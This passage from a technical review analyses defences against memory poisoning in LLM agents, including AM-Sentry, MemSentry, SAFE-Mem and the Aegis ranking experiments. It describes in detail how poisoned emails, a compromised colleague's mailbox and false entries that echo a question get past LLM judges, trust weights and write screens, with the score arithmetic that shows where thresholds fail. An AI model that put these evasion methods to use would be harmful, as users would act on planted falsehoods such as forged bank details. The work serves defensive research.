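Here n_b is the number of entries in a bin and N is the total number of entries. In the Gemini run, the accepted entries had a mean score of 1.0, but only 34% of them were harmless. That gap of 0.66, weighted by 82/151, contributes 0.36 to the error. The rejected entries could add as much as 0.30 more, depending on how many were harmless. The total error was therefore at least 0.36, on a scale where 0 is perfect.

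A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a scorer can be perfectly calibrated even if it gives every item the same number. If a third of all entries are sound, scoring each one 0.33 gives no calibration error but doesn't help in choosing between them. The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for sound entries and 0 for the rest. It depends on both calibration and how well the scorer separates sound entries from the rest.

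Both measures need a labelled sample. The operator draws entries at random from every part of the histogram, including rejected entries, and asks someone who can check the facts to label each one as sound or unsound. In the Gemini run, a reviewer who read just five accepted entries chosen at random would have had a 99.6% chance of finding at least one poisoned entry.

Poison would normally be much rarer. If it made up 1% of the accepted entries, more than a third of random samples of 100 entries would contain no poison. An operator could plant known poison in a test copy of the memory to measure how often the scorer misses it, but this only covers attacks that somebody has thought of.

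The clinical experiments were limited in this respect too. All 101 queries were variants of one trick, redirecting from one patient number to another. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also planned to vary the threshold, switch the sandbox on and off, and measure how often the defence rejected harmless entries, but they report results only for the two runs. Both models are now old, and newer ones might resist this trick better. The experiments also didn't test decay, because the GPT-4o-mini run stored nothing that could age and every accepted entry in the Gemini run still had a score of 1.0 at retrieval.

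### Scores tested against labelled facts

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a write gate on facts they had labelled in advance, half of them wrong. A language model rates five times how well the source text supports each fact, and the gate stores the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7. With Llama-3.3-70B on short artificial texts, 0.2% of the stored facts were wrong, whether the threshold was 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. As in the Gemini run, changing the threshold made little difference, but here the labels show that the scores were almost always right.

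Real conversations were harder for the gate. With Qwen2.5-32B, 34% of the facts that passed were wrong, and the gate rejected 42% of the correct facts, often because people had only implied them or spread them over several remarks. Zhang and Li were trying to catch a model's own mistakes, not attacks. If a hostile email states a false account number, the gate would probably let it through, because the email does support that number.

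An attacker can easily raise a trust score that depends on wording. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built a scorer that lowers trust for hedges such as "I think" and raises it for words such as "confirmed". False statements written in an authoritative style averaged 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones. Singh wrote both the statements and the scorer, and presents the result only as proof that an attacker who controls the text can control this kind of score.

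Singh's remedy is to cap the score according to the source:

trust score = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

In a simulation, 50 false statements from a source with a cap of 0.2 did not displace a belief that rested on four trusted statements. But accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when correct information came from a source capped at 0.3, because the cap limited its influence too. A cap would not have helped much in the hospital, where the attacker was an ordinary user writing through the same channel as the clinicians. The software would have needed some basis for assigning that user less trust.

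Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to calibrate memory scores in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. They used simulated tasks in which some of an agent's stored facts had gone out of date. They fitted a logistic regression to labelled examples to predict whether a stored fact was wrong. Its inputs included the fact's age, the trust in its source, the number of other entries that supported or contradicted it, and the original confidence score. They then adjusted the predictions to match the observed error rates.

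Calibration error fell from 0.319 for the original confidence scores to 0.082. With only a tenth of the training data, roughly 220 simulated cases, it fell to 0.114. When the agent relied on the original scores, 66% of cases ended in a harmful action. With a tenth of the data, 3.4% did, though the agent also held back 14% of safe actions. With half of the data or more, the agent took no harmful actions and held back no safe ones.

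These are good results for facts that have gone out of date, but they may not carry over to poisoning. Wang and colleagues included some wrong facts from trusted sources, but no attacker in their simulation chose entries to fool the model. An attacker could learn that recent, well-supported facts score highly and plant several that agree with each other.

Wang and colleagues also argue that no single threshold suits every action. Let *p* be the probability that a memory is wrong, *θ* the harm from acting on it if it is wrong, and *κ* the harm from not acting. If no further check is possible, the agent should act only when *p* × *θ* is at most *κ*. At the same *p*, a remembered address may be good enough for posting routine documents but not for shipping something valuable.

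This rule depends on an accurate *p*. If the hospital's agent had taken a trust score of 1.0 to mean that *p* was zero, it would have calculated zero expected harm from acting, even for a decision about a patient's medication. But about 66% of the entries with that score were poisoned. Wang and colleagues keep *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, so their system never treats a memory as certain, and a harmful enough mistake always justifies a check or a refusal.

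## Scoring memories by sender and risk: the AM-Sentry email assistant

The scorers in the clinical and conversational experiments rated entries mostly by their content. An email assistant can also use the sender's identity. AM-Sentry, a defence from July 2026, scores the sender's role together with the message's risk to decide whether the assistant may save the message to memory.

### The attack it was built against

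AM-Sentry's designers first tested their own attack, GhostWriter, on undefended assistants. In this attack, an outsider sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false claim about how the user's office works.

AM-Sentry's designers adapted five published memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL) to the same office job. Mem0 reduces a message to facts, Letta keeps the whole exchange, and ExpeL records plans that worked. Each system ran on four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The assistants built their memories from a simulated working week of 32 emails and invitations, and the designers then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each.

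The assistants stored about 98% of the poisoned messages, and about 60% of attacks later changed what an assistant did. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it, sometimes failed to store the claim. ExpeL was also the least likely to act on it, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. The designers think this is because ExpeL treats memories as past examples instead of authoritative facts.

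Each scenario had two versions, one written as a command and one that politely described a change at the office. PromptArmor's method, run on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the commands but only 6% of the polite descriptions. DataFilter detected neither kind. The AM-Sentry results below are for the polite versions.

The 98% figure is probably near the top of the range. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a rerun of GhostWriter on 12 other combinations of agent and memory software, where on average 41.8% of attempts stored the hostile content and 32.0% changed the agent's behaviour. Newer models haven't removed the problem. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems, including A-Mem, Letta and Mem0, on GPT-5.6-Luna and found all of them susceptible, to widely varying degrees.

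### The two looser saving policies

AM-Sentry has three saving policies of increasing strictness. Under the loosest, it saves any information that an LLM judge rates as likely to be useful later, with no check for safety.

The middle policy asks the judge for four scores from 0 to 1: the sender's origin (*o*), the reliability of the information (*r*), the type of entry (*t*) and its utility (*u*). Ordinary code then calculates

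usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and saves the entry if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. The designers' scoring guide gives the following vulnerability values:

| Type of entry | User (*o* = 1.0) | Internal mail (0.8) | Client (0.5) | Untrusted mail (0.2) | Unknown (0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (*t* = 1.0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
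| Workflow (0.7) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Preference (0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact details (0.1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact (0.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 25 combinations reach 0.6, so the vulnerability rule stops only instructions from untrusted or unknown senders and workflows from unknown senders. A false statement that the judge classes as a fact has zero vulnerability, whoever sent it. The usefulness score may still stop it, but an entry that the judge considers essential gets a usefulness score of at least 0.6, even if the judge rates its reliability as zero.

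### The seven-item checklist

Under the strictest policy, the judge scores seven items, each on a scale where 1.0 is safest. Source trust is 1.0 for the user, 0.8 for an internal contact, 0.3 for a client and 0.0 for an untrusted outsider.

The email about the paper supplier's new bank account shows how the rules work. The weights and thresholds below are AM-Sentry's, but the scores are illustrative. The supplier counts as a client, the closest role on the list.

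| Item | Scores 1.0 if the entry | Scores 0.0 if the entry | Supplier's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Has no potential for harm | Could change the agent's behaviour | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity | Discusses no sensitive data | Overrides sensitive data | 0.0 |
| Source trust | Comes from the user | Comes from an untrusted outsider | 0.3 |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with nothing stored | Contradicts several memories | 0.5 |
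| Instruction | Only informs | Gives directives | 1.0 |
| Verifiability | Can be verified | Can't be verified | 0.5 |
| Justification | Has a clear future use | Seems useless | 1.0 |

The code looks at vulnerability first and rejects anything below 0.6. A careful judge would probably score this email near zero, because a new account number changes where the agent sends money, and the process would end there. Suppose instead that the judge is lenient and gives it exactly 0.6. The code then averages sensitivity and source trust, which gives 0.15, and the last four items, which gives 0.75. The final score is

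0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.39.

The threshold is 0.4, so the policy narrowly rejects the email. If the judge had given verifiability 0.7 instead of 0.5, the score would have been 0.41 and the email would have passed. A language model's rating could easily vary by that much between two runs.

Source trust makes up only 30% of the final score, so the full distance between an untrusted outsider and the user is worth 0.3 points. A stranger's message that touches no sensitive data gets 0.3 points from the sensitivity item and needs only 0.1 more. Singh's cap prevents good marks elsewhere from making up for a doubtful sender, because it never lets trust in an entry exceed trust in its source.

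### A second judge and a screen at retrieval

The first judge has to read the message, so text in the message could manipulate it into giving high scores. When an entry passes the threshold, AM-Sentry therefore uses a second LLM judge to check the seven scores and the source metadata for signs of manipulation. For example, a source trust score of 1.0 for an unknown outside address would be a reason to drop the entry.

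Keeping the message text from the second judge is sensible because it gives an attacker little opportunity to address that judge directly. But the second judge can only detect scores that don't fit the metadata or each other. If the first judge accepts a plausible lie, the scores will look consistent. The designers tested the second judge only as part of the whole checklist, so its own contribution is unknown.

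The optional retrieval screen is another LLM judge that checks stored entries just before they reach the agent. It drops entries that are irrelevant to the current request, contain directives, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted outside source. It may keep a directive if the source is trusted. The two stricter saving policies label entries with their trust and type, which the screen can use, but under the loosest policy it has to infer both from the text. Running each of the three policies with and without the screen gives six configurations.

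### What the six configurations stopped

For comparison, the designers tested A-MAC, a filter that scores each candidate entry on utility, confidence, novelty, recency and type of content (*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, 2026). A-MAC doesn't look for attacks, and it let through 84% of the poisoned messages on average.

The table shows the storage rates for each saving policy, then the share of attacks that changed an assistant's behaviour after the designers added the screen. The last column is for A-Mem with the saving policy but no screen.

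| Saving policy | Poisoned messages stored | Attacks that worked with the screen | Effect on A-Mem's normal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness question | Nearly all on Gemini, about 97% on GPT-5.4-mini, about 80% on DeepSeek | Similar to the four scores | Llama loses useful memories; GPT-5.4-mini makes fewer correct tool calls |
| Four scores | 70–84% on Gemini, 71% at the lowest on GPT-5.4-mini, little change on DeepSeek | Similar to the usefulness question | Answers sometimes better than with no defence |
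| Checklist | 15% on average on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini; 77% on Llama | Below 12% on average; 20% on Llama | Slightly less accurate recall |

The checklist had by far the largest effect on what the assistants stored, but only when the judge was a capable model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, struggled with the checklist's strict format and admitted 77% of the attacks. With the usefulness question instead, it blocked harmful and harmless messages alike.

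The screen's added benefit over the checklist is harder to determine, because the 15% is a storage rate and the 12% is the share of attacks that worked from end to end. Without a defence, assistants acted on roughly 60% of the poisoned entries they had stored. At that rate, 15% stored would lead to about 9% acted on, even without the screen. The published averages therefore don't show a clear benefit from the screen on the three stronger models. The screen probably did more on Llama, where the checklist let through 77% but only 20% of attacks worked.

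The designers tested normal work with questions and tasks about the simulated week, some involving details that had changed, such as a rescheduled meeting. On A-Mem, the checklist or the screen lowered the match between the assistant's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek was the steadiest model. Correct tool use on GPT-5.4-mini generally improved as the policy became stricter. ExpeL's results fell more as the policies tightened, Letta's also fell on Llama, and MemoryOS's were erratic on Llama.

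These losses are small, but the test may not have been hard enough to reveal larger ones. The designers do not report how often legitimate mail from outside the company was wrongly quarantined. Their five published examples of harmless messages all come from inside the company, while their sample attack comes from an outside vendor. If the rest of the test is similar, a policy of distrusting every outsider would score well on both safety and usefulness. A salesperson's inbox would be a harder test, because most of the valuable information in it comes from clients.

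The designers also chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. Other tests of LLM judges give conflicting results. In *MemPoison* (2026), a judge that checked memories as they were written was second only to a combined defence, which cut harmful behaviour from 62.6% to 10.7%. In *MemForm* (2026), a judge reduced attack success on DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 58.8% to 57.5%.

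This is partly because many *MemForm* attacks use experiences that are each valid on their own. They mislead the agent through which experiences it keeps or the order in which it combines them, so a judge that reads single entries has nothing false to find. But the judge did hardly better when the attack corrupted the content itself, with attack success falling from 31.7% to 30.7%.

### A compromised colleague and a truthful client

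AM-Sentry's source scores reflect the sender's relationship to the user, which is an imperfect guide to whether a message is true. Suppose an attacker takes over a colleague's mailbox and sends the false account number from there. Source trust rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If the other scores are unchanged, this raises the final score from 0.39 to 0.54, and the policy saves the entry. The second judge has no grounds to object, because the sender really is an internal contact.

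Even if the colleague hasn't been compromised, he might believe the forged email and forward it to the person who pays the invoices, and the assistant could then treat the claim as internal mail.

Stronger proof of identity wouldn't solve this. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the same point about defences that cryptographically sign each memory entry. A signature proves that an authorised component wrote the entry, but an attacker who has taken over that component can sign false entries too.

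If the supplier really has changed banks, its notice gets the same 0.39 as the forgery, and the policy drops it. The source score depends on the sender's role rather than its record, so a supplier that has sent accurate notices for ten years gets the same source score as one that signed its first contract last week.

The vulnerability item offers some protection against the compromised colleague because its hard limit applies regardless of source trust. But the limit also applies to the user. Under the guide's wording, an instruction from the user to copy her deputy on all contracts "could change agent behavior" and should score 0.0. The judge presumably makes an exception for legitimate instructions. If so, the protection depends on how well the judge can identify them, which is the judgment the fixed rules were supposed to support.

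### Adding a third outcome

AM-Sentry either saves an entry or discards it, with no queue for human review. The simplest change would be to hold entries with final scores close to the threshold, say between 0.3 and 0.5. The supplier's genuine notice would then wait in the queue until the bookkeeper had phoned to check it. But the compromised colleague's message, at 0.54, would still go straight into memory. Holding every change of payment details, whoever sends it, would send both to review. AM-Sentry could do this by queuing entries from known senders that fail the vulnerability test, instead of rejecting them.

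*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a system with three outcomes: accept, review and quarantine. It gives a verified insider a trust score of 1.0, a verified outsider 0.5 and an unverified outsider 0.0. The risk score adds points for distrust of the source, dangerous content, lack of authorisation, the number of systems affected and the projected damage to security. The system quarantines a message when its risk score reaches 0.70. For a verified insider, distrust and projected damage are both zero by definition, and the other three parts total at most 0.60. The system therefore never automatically quarantines a verified insider's message and leaves the dangerous ones to a reviewer.

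This handles a compromised colleague better than AM-Sentry's two outcomes do, provided that the software recognises the danger. Roy and Basu tested four text classifiers on requests from an insider with full access. The best sent 91% of the security-sensitive requests to review and the worst sent 2.7%. None could reliably tell apart near-identical requests that differed in one important detail, such as whether the system's owner had approved the change. The best got three of ten such pairs right.

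MemSentry quarantines everything from unverified outsiders, so it caught every external attack in the test, but it would also quarantine every honest message from a new client. It accepts an ordinary entry only if the sender's trust score is above 0.5, and a verified client's score is exactly 0.5, so even a verified client's note about a preferred meeting time would need a person's approval.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, propose another outcome, keeping an outsider's claim but limiting its uses. Their system stores a statement from an email as a description of what the email said. The agent can retrieve this description to answer a question about the email, but not as the user's own preference, rule or permission. If the bookkeeper asks what the supplier wrote, the agent can report the new account number. If she asks it to pay the invoice and the new number appears only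 in that description, the software refuses the payment.

Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on the attack cases that Dash and colleagues had assembled. With GPT-5.6-terra, attacks succeeded in 26.7% of cases without a defence and in 2.6% with SAFE-Mem. A defence that refused entries because of their origin did about as well, at 2.7%, but the agent could then answer only 9.6% of questions about things the user had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with 86.3% with SAFE-Mem.

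Limiting how a claim can be used lets the agent remember most outside messages without acting on them, so those messages need no reviewer. The bookkeeper still has to make the phone call to find out whether the supplier has changed banks. She can then put the confirmed account number in her payment request.

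## Trust as a ranking weight: the Aegis memory experiments

SAFE-Mem limits what an agent may do with an outsider's claim. Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents, instead makes the claim less likely to reach the agent by storing it and ranking it below entries from better sources. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis against plain false statements. At one setting the ranking made no measurable difference, and at another it could hide almost everything from untrusted sources, true or false. These findings are easier to believe because they are unfavorable to Aegis and Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, the company behind it.

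### The write screen and the ranking formula

Aegis gives each entry a trust label based on the channel it arrived on. A user's own messages are normally "internal", while tool output, web pages and notes from other agents are "untrusted". The program that writes an entry can give it a lower label than the program's own, but not a higher one. The label does not measure whether the entry is accurate.

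New entries go through a screen with four stages:

1. Input validation checks the length, the encoding and the structure of the metadata.
2. A sensitive-data detector looks for passwords, access keys, card numbers and personal details.
3. Fixed rules look for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
4. A language model classifies entries that come from untrusted or unknown channels, that other agents can read, or that the fixed rules have flagged. It rejects an entry if its confidence in an attack is 0.8 or higher. Below that it can only add a flag.

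At retrieval, Aegis fetches more entries than it needs and reorders them by a weighted sum:

score = *w_s* × similarity + *w_t* × trust + (smaller terms for past usefulness, age and provenance metadata)

The label determines the trust value.

| Label | Untrusted | Unknown | Internal | Privileged | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust value | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.0 |

Aegis shipped with a similarity weight *w_s* of 0.60 and a trust weight *w_t* of 0.15. Because the formula is a sum, an entry with zero trust can still appear in the results if it is similar enough to the question. Anyone who can guess the question can write text that resembles it.

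### Three false statements for each question

Karunanidhi ran the test on LongMemEval, a public benchmark in which the answer to each question must be found among about 50 chat sessions. Each question had its own memory of roughly 250 entries, one for every exchange between user and assistant. Aegis retrieved 15 of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone or reply that they didn't contain the answer. Claude answered 102 of 120 questions correctly, a score of 0.850.

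To poison the memory, Karunanidhi gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each question with its true answer and had it write three short exchanges asserting a false answer. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, and a planted exchange puts the number at 15. The exchanges reuse the question's wording but contain no commands, and Karunanidhi did not refine them. The 360 planted exchanges made up about 1.2% of the stored entries. They were labeled untrusted, and the genuine chats were labeled internal.

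With the trust term off, accuracy fell to 0.300, or 36 right answers. Karunanidhi reports this as 35% utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without an attack (0.300 / 0.850). A false entry ranked first for every question, and 3 of the 15 retrieved entries were false.

The model usually failed to answer correctly even with the true statement in its context alongside the false ones. In a later run with the same poison, also with the trust term off, the retrieved entries still included genuine evidence for 99% of the questions, yet accuracy was 0.317.

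Karunanidhi describes this as the weakest attack of its kind that could be built. That is fair as a description of how the poison was written, but the attacker had an advantage that outsiders rarely have: the generating model was given the exact question and its correct answer. Each of the 120 questions was also a target. The 1.2% figure therefore shows how little poison it takes to spoil answers to questions the attacker has anticipated, not that the same amount would spoil answers to other questions.

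### Why the screen refused none of them

The screen refused none of the 360 false entries, which contained nothing to catch except the error itself. A sentence that says the user has 15 playlists looks just like one that says 20, and a filter could tell which is wrong only if it already had the correct number. *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, a post by Zep, another maker of memory software, also says that a fluent false statement has no marker for a content filter to find.

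Karunanidhi describes the screen in this test as the same four-stage one that caught 83% of indirect injections, so it included the language model. Besides refusing an entry, the screen can flag it and store it anyway, which is the default response to a suspected injection in version 2.4.0 of Aegis Memory, an earlier release. Karunanidhi doesn't report how many of the 360 entries were flagged. Probably very few were, since they contain none of the phrases that the rules look for, but the number of refusals can't confirm that.

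The result also doesn't rule out every check on the write path, because Karunanidhi's argument applies only to screens that read the new text alone. In this test, the memory contained the true statement for nearly every question, so a contradiction check could have compared the false statement with it. Aegis has a check that links stored entries that make incompatible claims, with a confidence and a reason, and lets a person keep one, both or neither. Karunanidhi didn't test it on the 360 entries, which would have been useful because two different numbers of playlists should be about the easiest contradiction to find.

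The screen performs much better against the attacks it targets. Karunanidhi compared it with other detectors on direct injections, which address the model openly, and indirect injections, which arrive inside tool output. The last column of the table shows how often each detector flagged harmless sentences containing words typical of an attack.

| Detector | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
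|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all four stages with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

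A false positive rate of 42.8% is too high for a write path, because an agent that helps with computer security would lose about two in five of its harmless notes that use such words. Aegis has a much lower rate. Karunanidhi's abstract reports a recall of 83.2% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, but those figures come from different configurations. The full screen had a false positive rate of 3.5%.

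Haiku on its own caught more than the full screen that uses it, with the same false positive rate. The first three stages seem useful mainly because they are fast. They take tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the DeBERTa detectors, so Aegis can run them on every write and call a model for only some writes.

Their 62% detection rate on indirect injections is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all 155 catches came from the sensitive-data detector, which flagged text resembling login details in the attackers' commands. The injection rules caught none. An attack seeking something other than credentials might have gone undetected. The same detector rejected 109 of the 124,462 genuine exchanges as suspected leaks, though none of them contained an answer.

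Filters for document collections can likewise depend on incidental features of the test attack. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of such filters, reports that the best one it re-implemented, RAGuard, missed 19% of poisoned passages when they carried a prefix that the attack's code adds, and 76% without the prefix.

### How much similarity the trust term can outweigh

If the screen can't recognise a false statement, the ranking has to keep it from doing harm. Suppose an untrusted entry has similarity *s_u* to the question and an internal entry has similarity *s_i*, and the smaller terms are equal. The untrusted entry has a trust value of 0 and the internal one 0.7, so the untrusted entry ranks higher when

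*w_s* × *s_u* > *w_s* × *s_i* + *w_t* × 0.7

Subtracting *w_s* × *s_i* from both sides and dividing by *w_s* gives

*s_u* − *s_i* > *w_t* × 0.7 / *w_s*

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest lead in similarity that the trust term can cancel. At the shipped weights it is 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false entries had a lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence because they echoed the question, so they still ranked higher. Karunanidhi admits choosing the shipped weight by intuition, without first calculating this margin.

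Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. The margin becomes 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544, which is more than the attacker's lead.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Utility retained | False entries' share of retrieved places | Questions with a false entry first | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Attack, no trust term | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% | – |
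| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% | 0.80 |
| Attack, raised weight | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% | 0.0015 |

The *p* values come from McNemar's test, which compares two configurations on the same questions and counts only those that one got right and the other got wrong. A value of 0.80 means a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 80% of the time. The shipped weights gained two right answers out of 120.

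They had some effect, because a genuine entry ranked first for 13% of the questions. The lead of 0.32 must therefore be an average or typical value, with some false entries below the margin. But all the false entries stayed among the 15, and changing their order barely affected the answers.

Raising the trust weight recovered 21 of the 66 correct answers lost to the attack.

### When the answers come from an untrusted channel

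In the first experiment, only the false entries carried the untrusted label, so the label perfectly separated false entries from true ones. No memory in real use would have such a reliable label. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory to remove this advantage.

In Corpus M, about 19% of the entries were harmless exchanges relabelled as untrusted and 1.2% were the same false statements, so about 94% of the untrusted entries were harmless. Raising the trust weight still increased accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700 (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹⁰), but the relabelled exchanges never contained an answer, so the agent lost no answers when they disappeared.

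Karunanidhi calls 0.700 an upper bound, partly because hiding these exchanges also removed some distractions. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result. The same questions, poison and weights gave only 0.475 in the first corpus, and the model received 15 entries in both cases. Karunanidhi doesn't explain the gap.

Corpus N contained no poison, and the entries holding the answers were labelled untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 without the trust term and fell to 0.042, or 5 right answers out of 120, at the raised weight (*p* ≈ 10⁻²⁹). No entry with an answer reached the model for any question, so the memory was useless. The model said it couldn't answer in 96% of its replies, which is better than inventing something.

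An email assistant could easily end up in this position, because clients' addresses, suppliers' prices and changed meeting times all arrive from outside. The AM-Sentry experiments did not establish how much of this information a defence would lose.

Corpus N is an extreme case, and Karunanidhi presents it as one. The loss should be proportional to the share of answers held in untrusted entries, so an agent with a tenth of its answers there would fail on about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer. An attacker could cause this loss by routing true information through an untrusted channel, and a cautious developer could cause it accidentally by labelling a reliable source as untrusted.

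### Why the exclusion was total

Take an untrusted entry that contains the answer and has a similarity of 0.60 to the question. At the raised weight it scores

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.270

An internal entry on a barely related subject, with a similarity of 0.10, scores

0.45 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.290

The barely related entry ranks higher than the answer, as does any internal entry with a similarity above 0.056. Fifteen such entries leave no place for the answer, and a memory of 250 exchanges with one user will nearly always contain that many.

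Now take a false entry that closely echoes the question and has a similarity of 0.85. It scores 0.383, and only internal entries with a similarity above 0.306 outrank it. There may be fewer than 15 of those, in which case the false entry still reaches the model. (The similarities in both examples are illustrative.)

This probably explains why false entries still held 8.8% of the places in the first corpus, or about 1.3 per question, even though the paper by Karunanidhi describes the raised weight as making it impossible for untrusted entries to rank. The paper's arithmetic shows only that an untrusted entry can't outrank an internal one with a similarity of about 0.5 or more. It can still take a lower place among the 15. Harmless untrusted entries held no places in Corpus M or Corpus N so, as far as results from different corpora can be compared, the raised weight excluded harmless outside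 content more completely than it excluded the attack's false entries.

Attack success rate would not reveal this kind of damage, because a defence that stops the memory from returning anything from outside would get a perfect score. The recent *MemForm* benchmark does count the damage, by treating a blocked reply as both a failed attack and an error in the agent's task.

In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a judge checked answers to 200 questions on an unpoisoned document collection and confirmed 87 as correct when no defence was used. With TrustRAG, a filter against poisoned documents, it still confirmed only 20 of those 87. The judge was often undecided and counted just 5 of the 87 as definitely lost, so the true loss may be much smaller than the drop to 20 suggests. Defences are even harder to compare across papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*,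 surveyed 118 papers on defences for systems that answer from retrieved documents and found that the papers used incompatible measures, datasets and assumptions about the attacker.

### Whether any weight could work

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is both strong enough to resist an attacker and mild enough to spare honest outside content, at least with similarities like those in the test. But the experiments covered only two widely separated settings and nothing between them. A trust weight of 0.25 and a similarity weight of 0.50, for instance, would give a margin of 0.35, just above the attacker's lead of 0.32.

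Part of the conclusion nevertheless holds for every setting, because it follows from how entries are ranked. Two untrusted entries have the same trust value, so changing the trust weight never changes their order. If the smaller terms are equal, the one closer to the question ranks higher. A false entry that echoes the question therefore stays ahead of an honest entry on the same channel, and any weight large enough to push the false one out of the 15 places also pushes out the honest one.

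A moderate weight might have the more modest effect of ranking a true internal statement above the false ones while keeping them all in view. An honest untrusted entry would then stay in view if fewer than 15 internal entries came within 0.35 of its similarity. How often that happens depends on the spread of similarity values, which the paper doesn't report and which differs between embedding models.

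The benefit might be small in any case, because moving false statements down the list helps less than removing them. At the raised weight, a false entry ranked first for only 2% of the questions, but accuracy was still little more than half of what it had been.

Karunanidhi's attacker wrote each false entry once and never tried it against the retrieval software. An attacker who rewrote the text until it matched the question more closely would gain more than 0.32, and the defender would need a still larger margin. The simplicity of the attack therefore strengthens the case against the trust weight. But the write screen's other results remain open, because Karunanidhi planned to test the screen against an attacker who adapts and did not finish in time.

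All the tests used one memory system, one embedding model and one model to read the entries. A reading model less inclined to accept the entries might have detected that three similar exchanges contradicted an older one. Karunanidhi also didn't test what happens if the model can see each entry's label. Zep recommends attaching the source to every fact sent to the model, so that the model can treat a customer's claim differently from a company record.

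Finer labels might also help. Aegis gives a trust value of zero both to a web page nobody has seen before and to a tool the company uses every day. A memory that separated the two could demote the page without hiding the tool's output. It still could not choose between two claims from the same tool.

### A cap on untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a limit on how many retrieved items can be untrusted, while reserving some places for them. Untrusted content could then never fill the whole context, however similar it was to the question, but some would always get in. Karunanidhi has not built this and claims only that the results point towards it.

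A cap of three would have changed nothing in the main experiment, because false entries took exactly 3 of the 15 places. A cap of one would have left a single false entry beside the true ones. The test with the raised weight gives a rough idea of the result, since it cut false entries to about 1.3 per question and brought accuracy to 0.475. But 1.3 is an average, and some questions may have had three false entries and others none, so it isn't enough to predict the effect of a cap of one.

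In Corpus N, a cap would almost certainly have done better than the raised weight. With the trust term off, untrusted entries filled just over half of the 15 retrieved places. A cap of three would have kept the three closest. That should be enough for a question about one fact, but perhaps not for one that combines facts from several conversations.

The difficult case is a memory in which both the answer and the poison come from outside. The untrusted entries then compete for the reserved places, and those that match the question most closely rank highest, so three false entries could take all three places. Karunanidhi argues that a quota cannot reduce genuine evidence to zero. This is true when nobody is attacking or when the evidence is trusted, but not when an attacker can fill the reserved places that untrusted evidence depends on.

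A cap could help with the email about the paper supplier's new bank account. The January entry with the old account is internal, and the email is untrusted. At the shipped weights, an email phrased like the payment request could rank first. At the raised weight, the agent might never see the email, even if the supplier had changed banks. With a cap, both would probably reach the agent, which could notice the conflict and ask the bookkeeper. The agent still shouldn't choose an account from memory. Zep advises that the payment software look up the approved account in the company's supplier records every time.

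Caps should be most useful against floods, in which an attacker repeats one claim many times. Singh's simulation set four trusted statements against a growing number of false ones. A memory that followed the majority withstood three false statements but not ten. If a cap had let through only three of the ten, the four true statements would have stayed in the majority. A language model doesn't follow the majority so strictly, though, as the three playlist exchanges showed.

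Singh's own defence, which caps trust by source instead of counting entries, worked only for sources with a trust value of 0.5 or less and failed above about 0.55. It therefore depends on someone setting that value correctly for each source.

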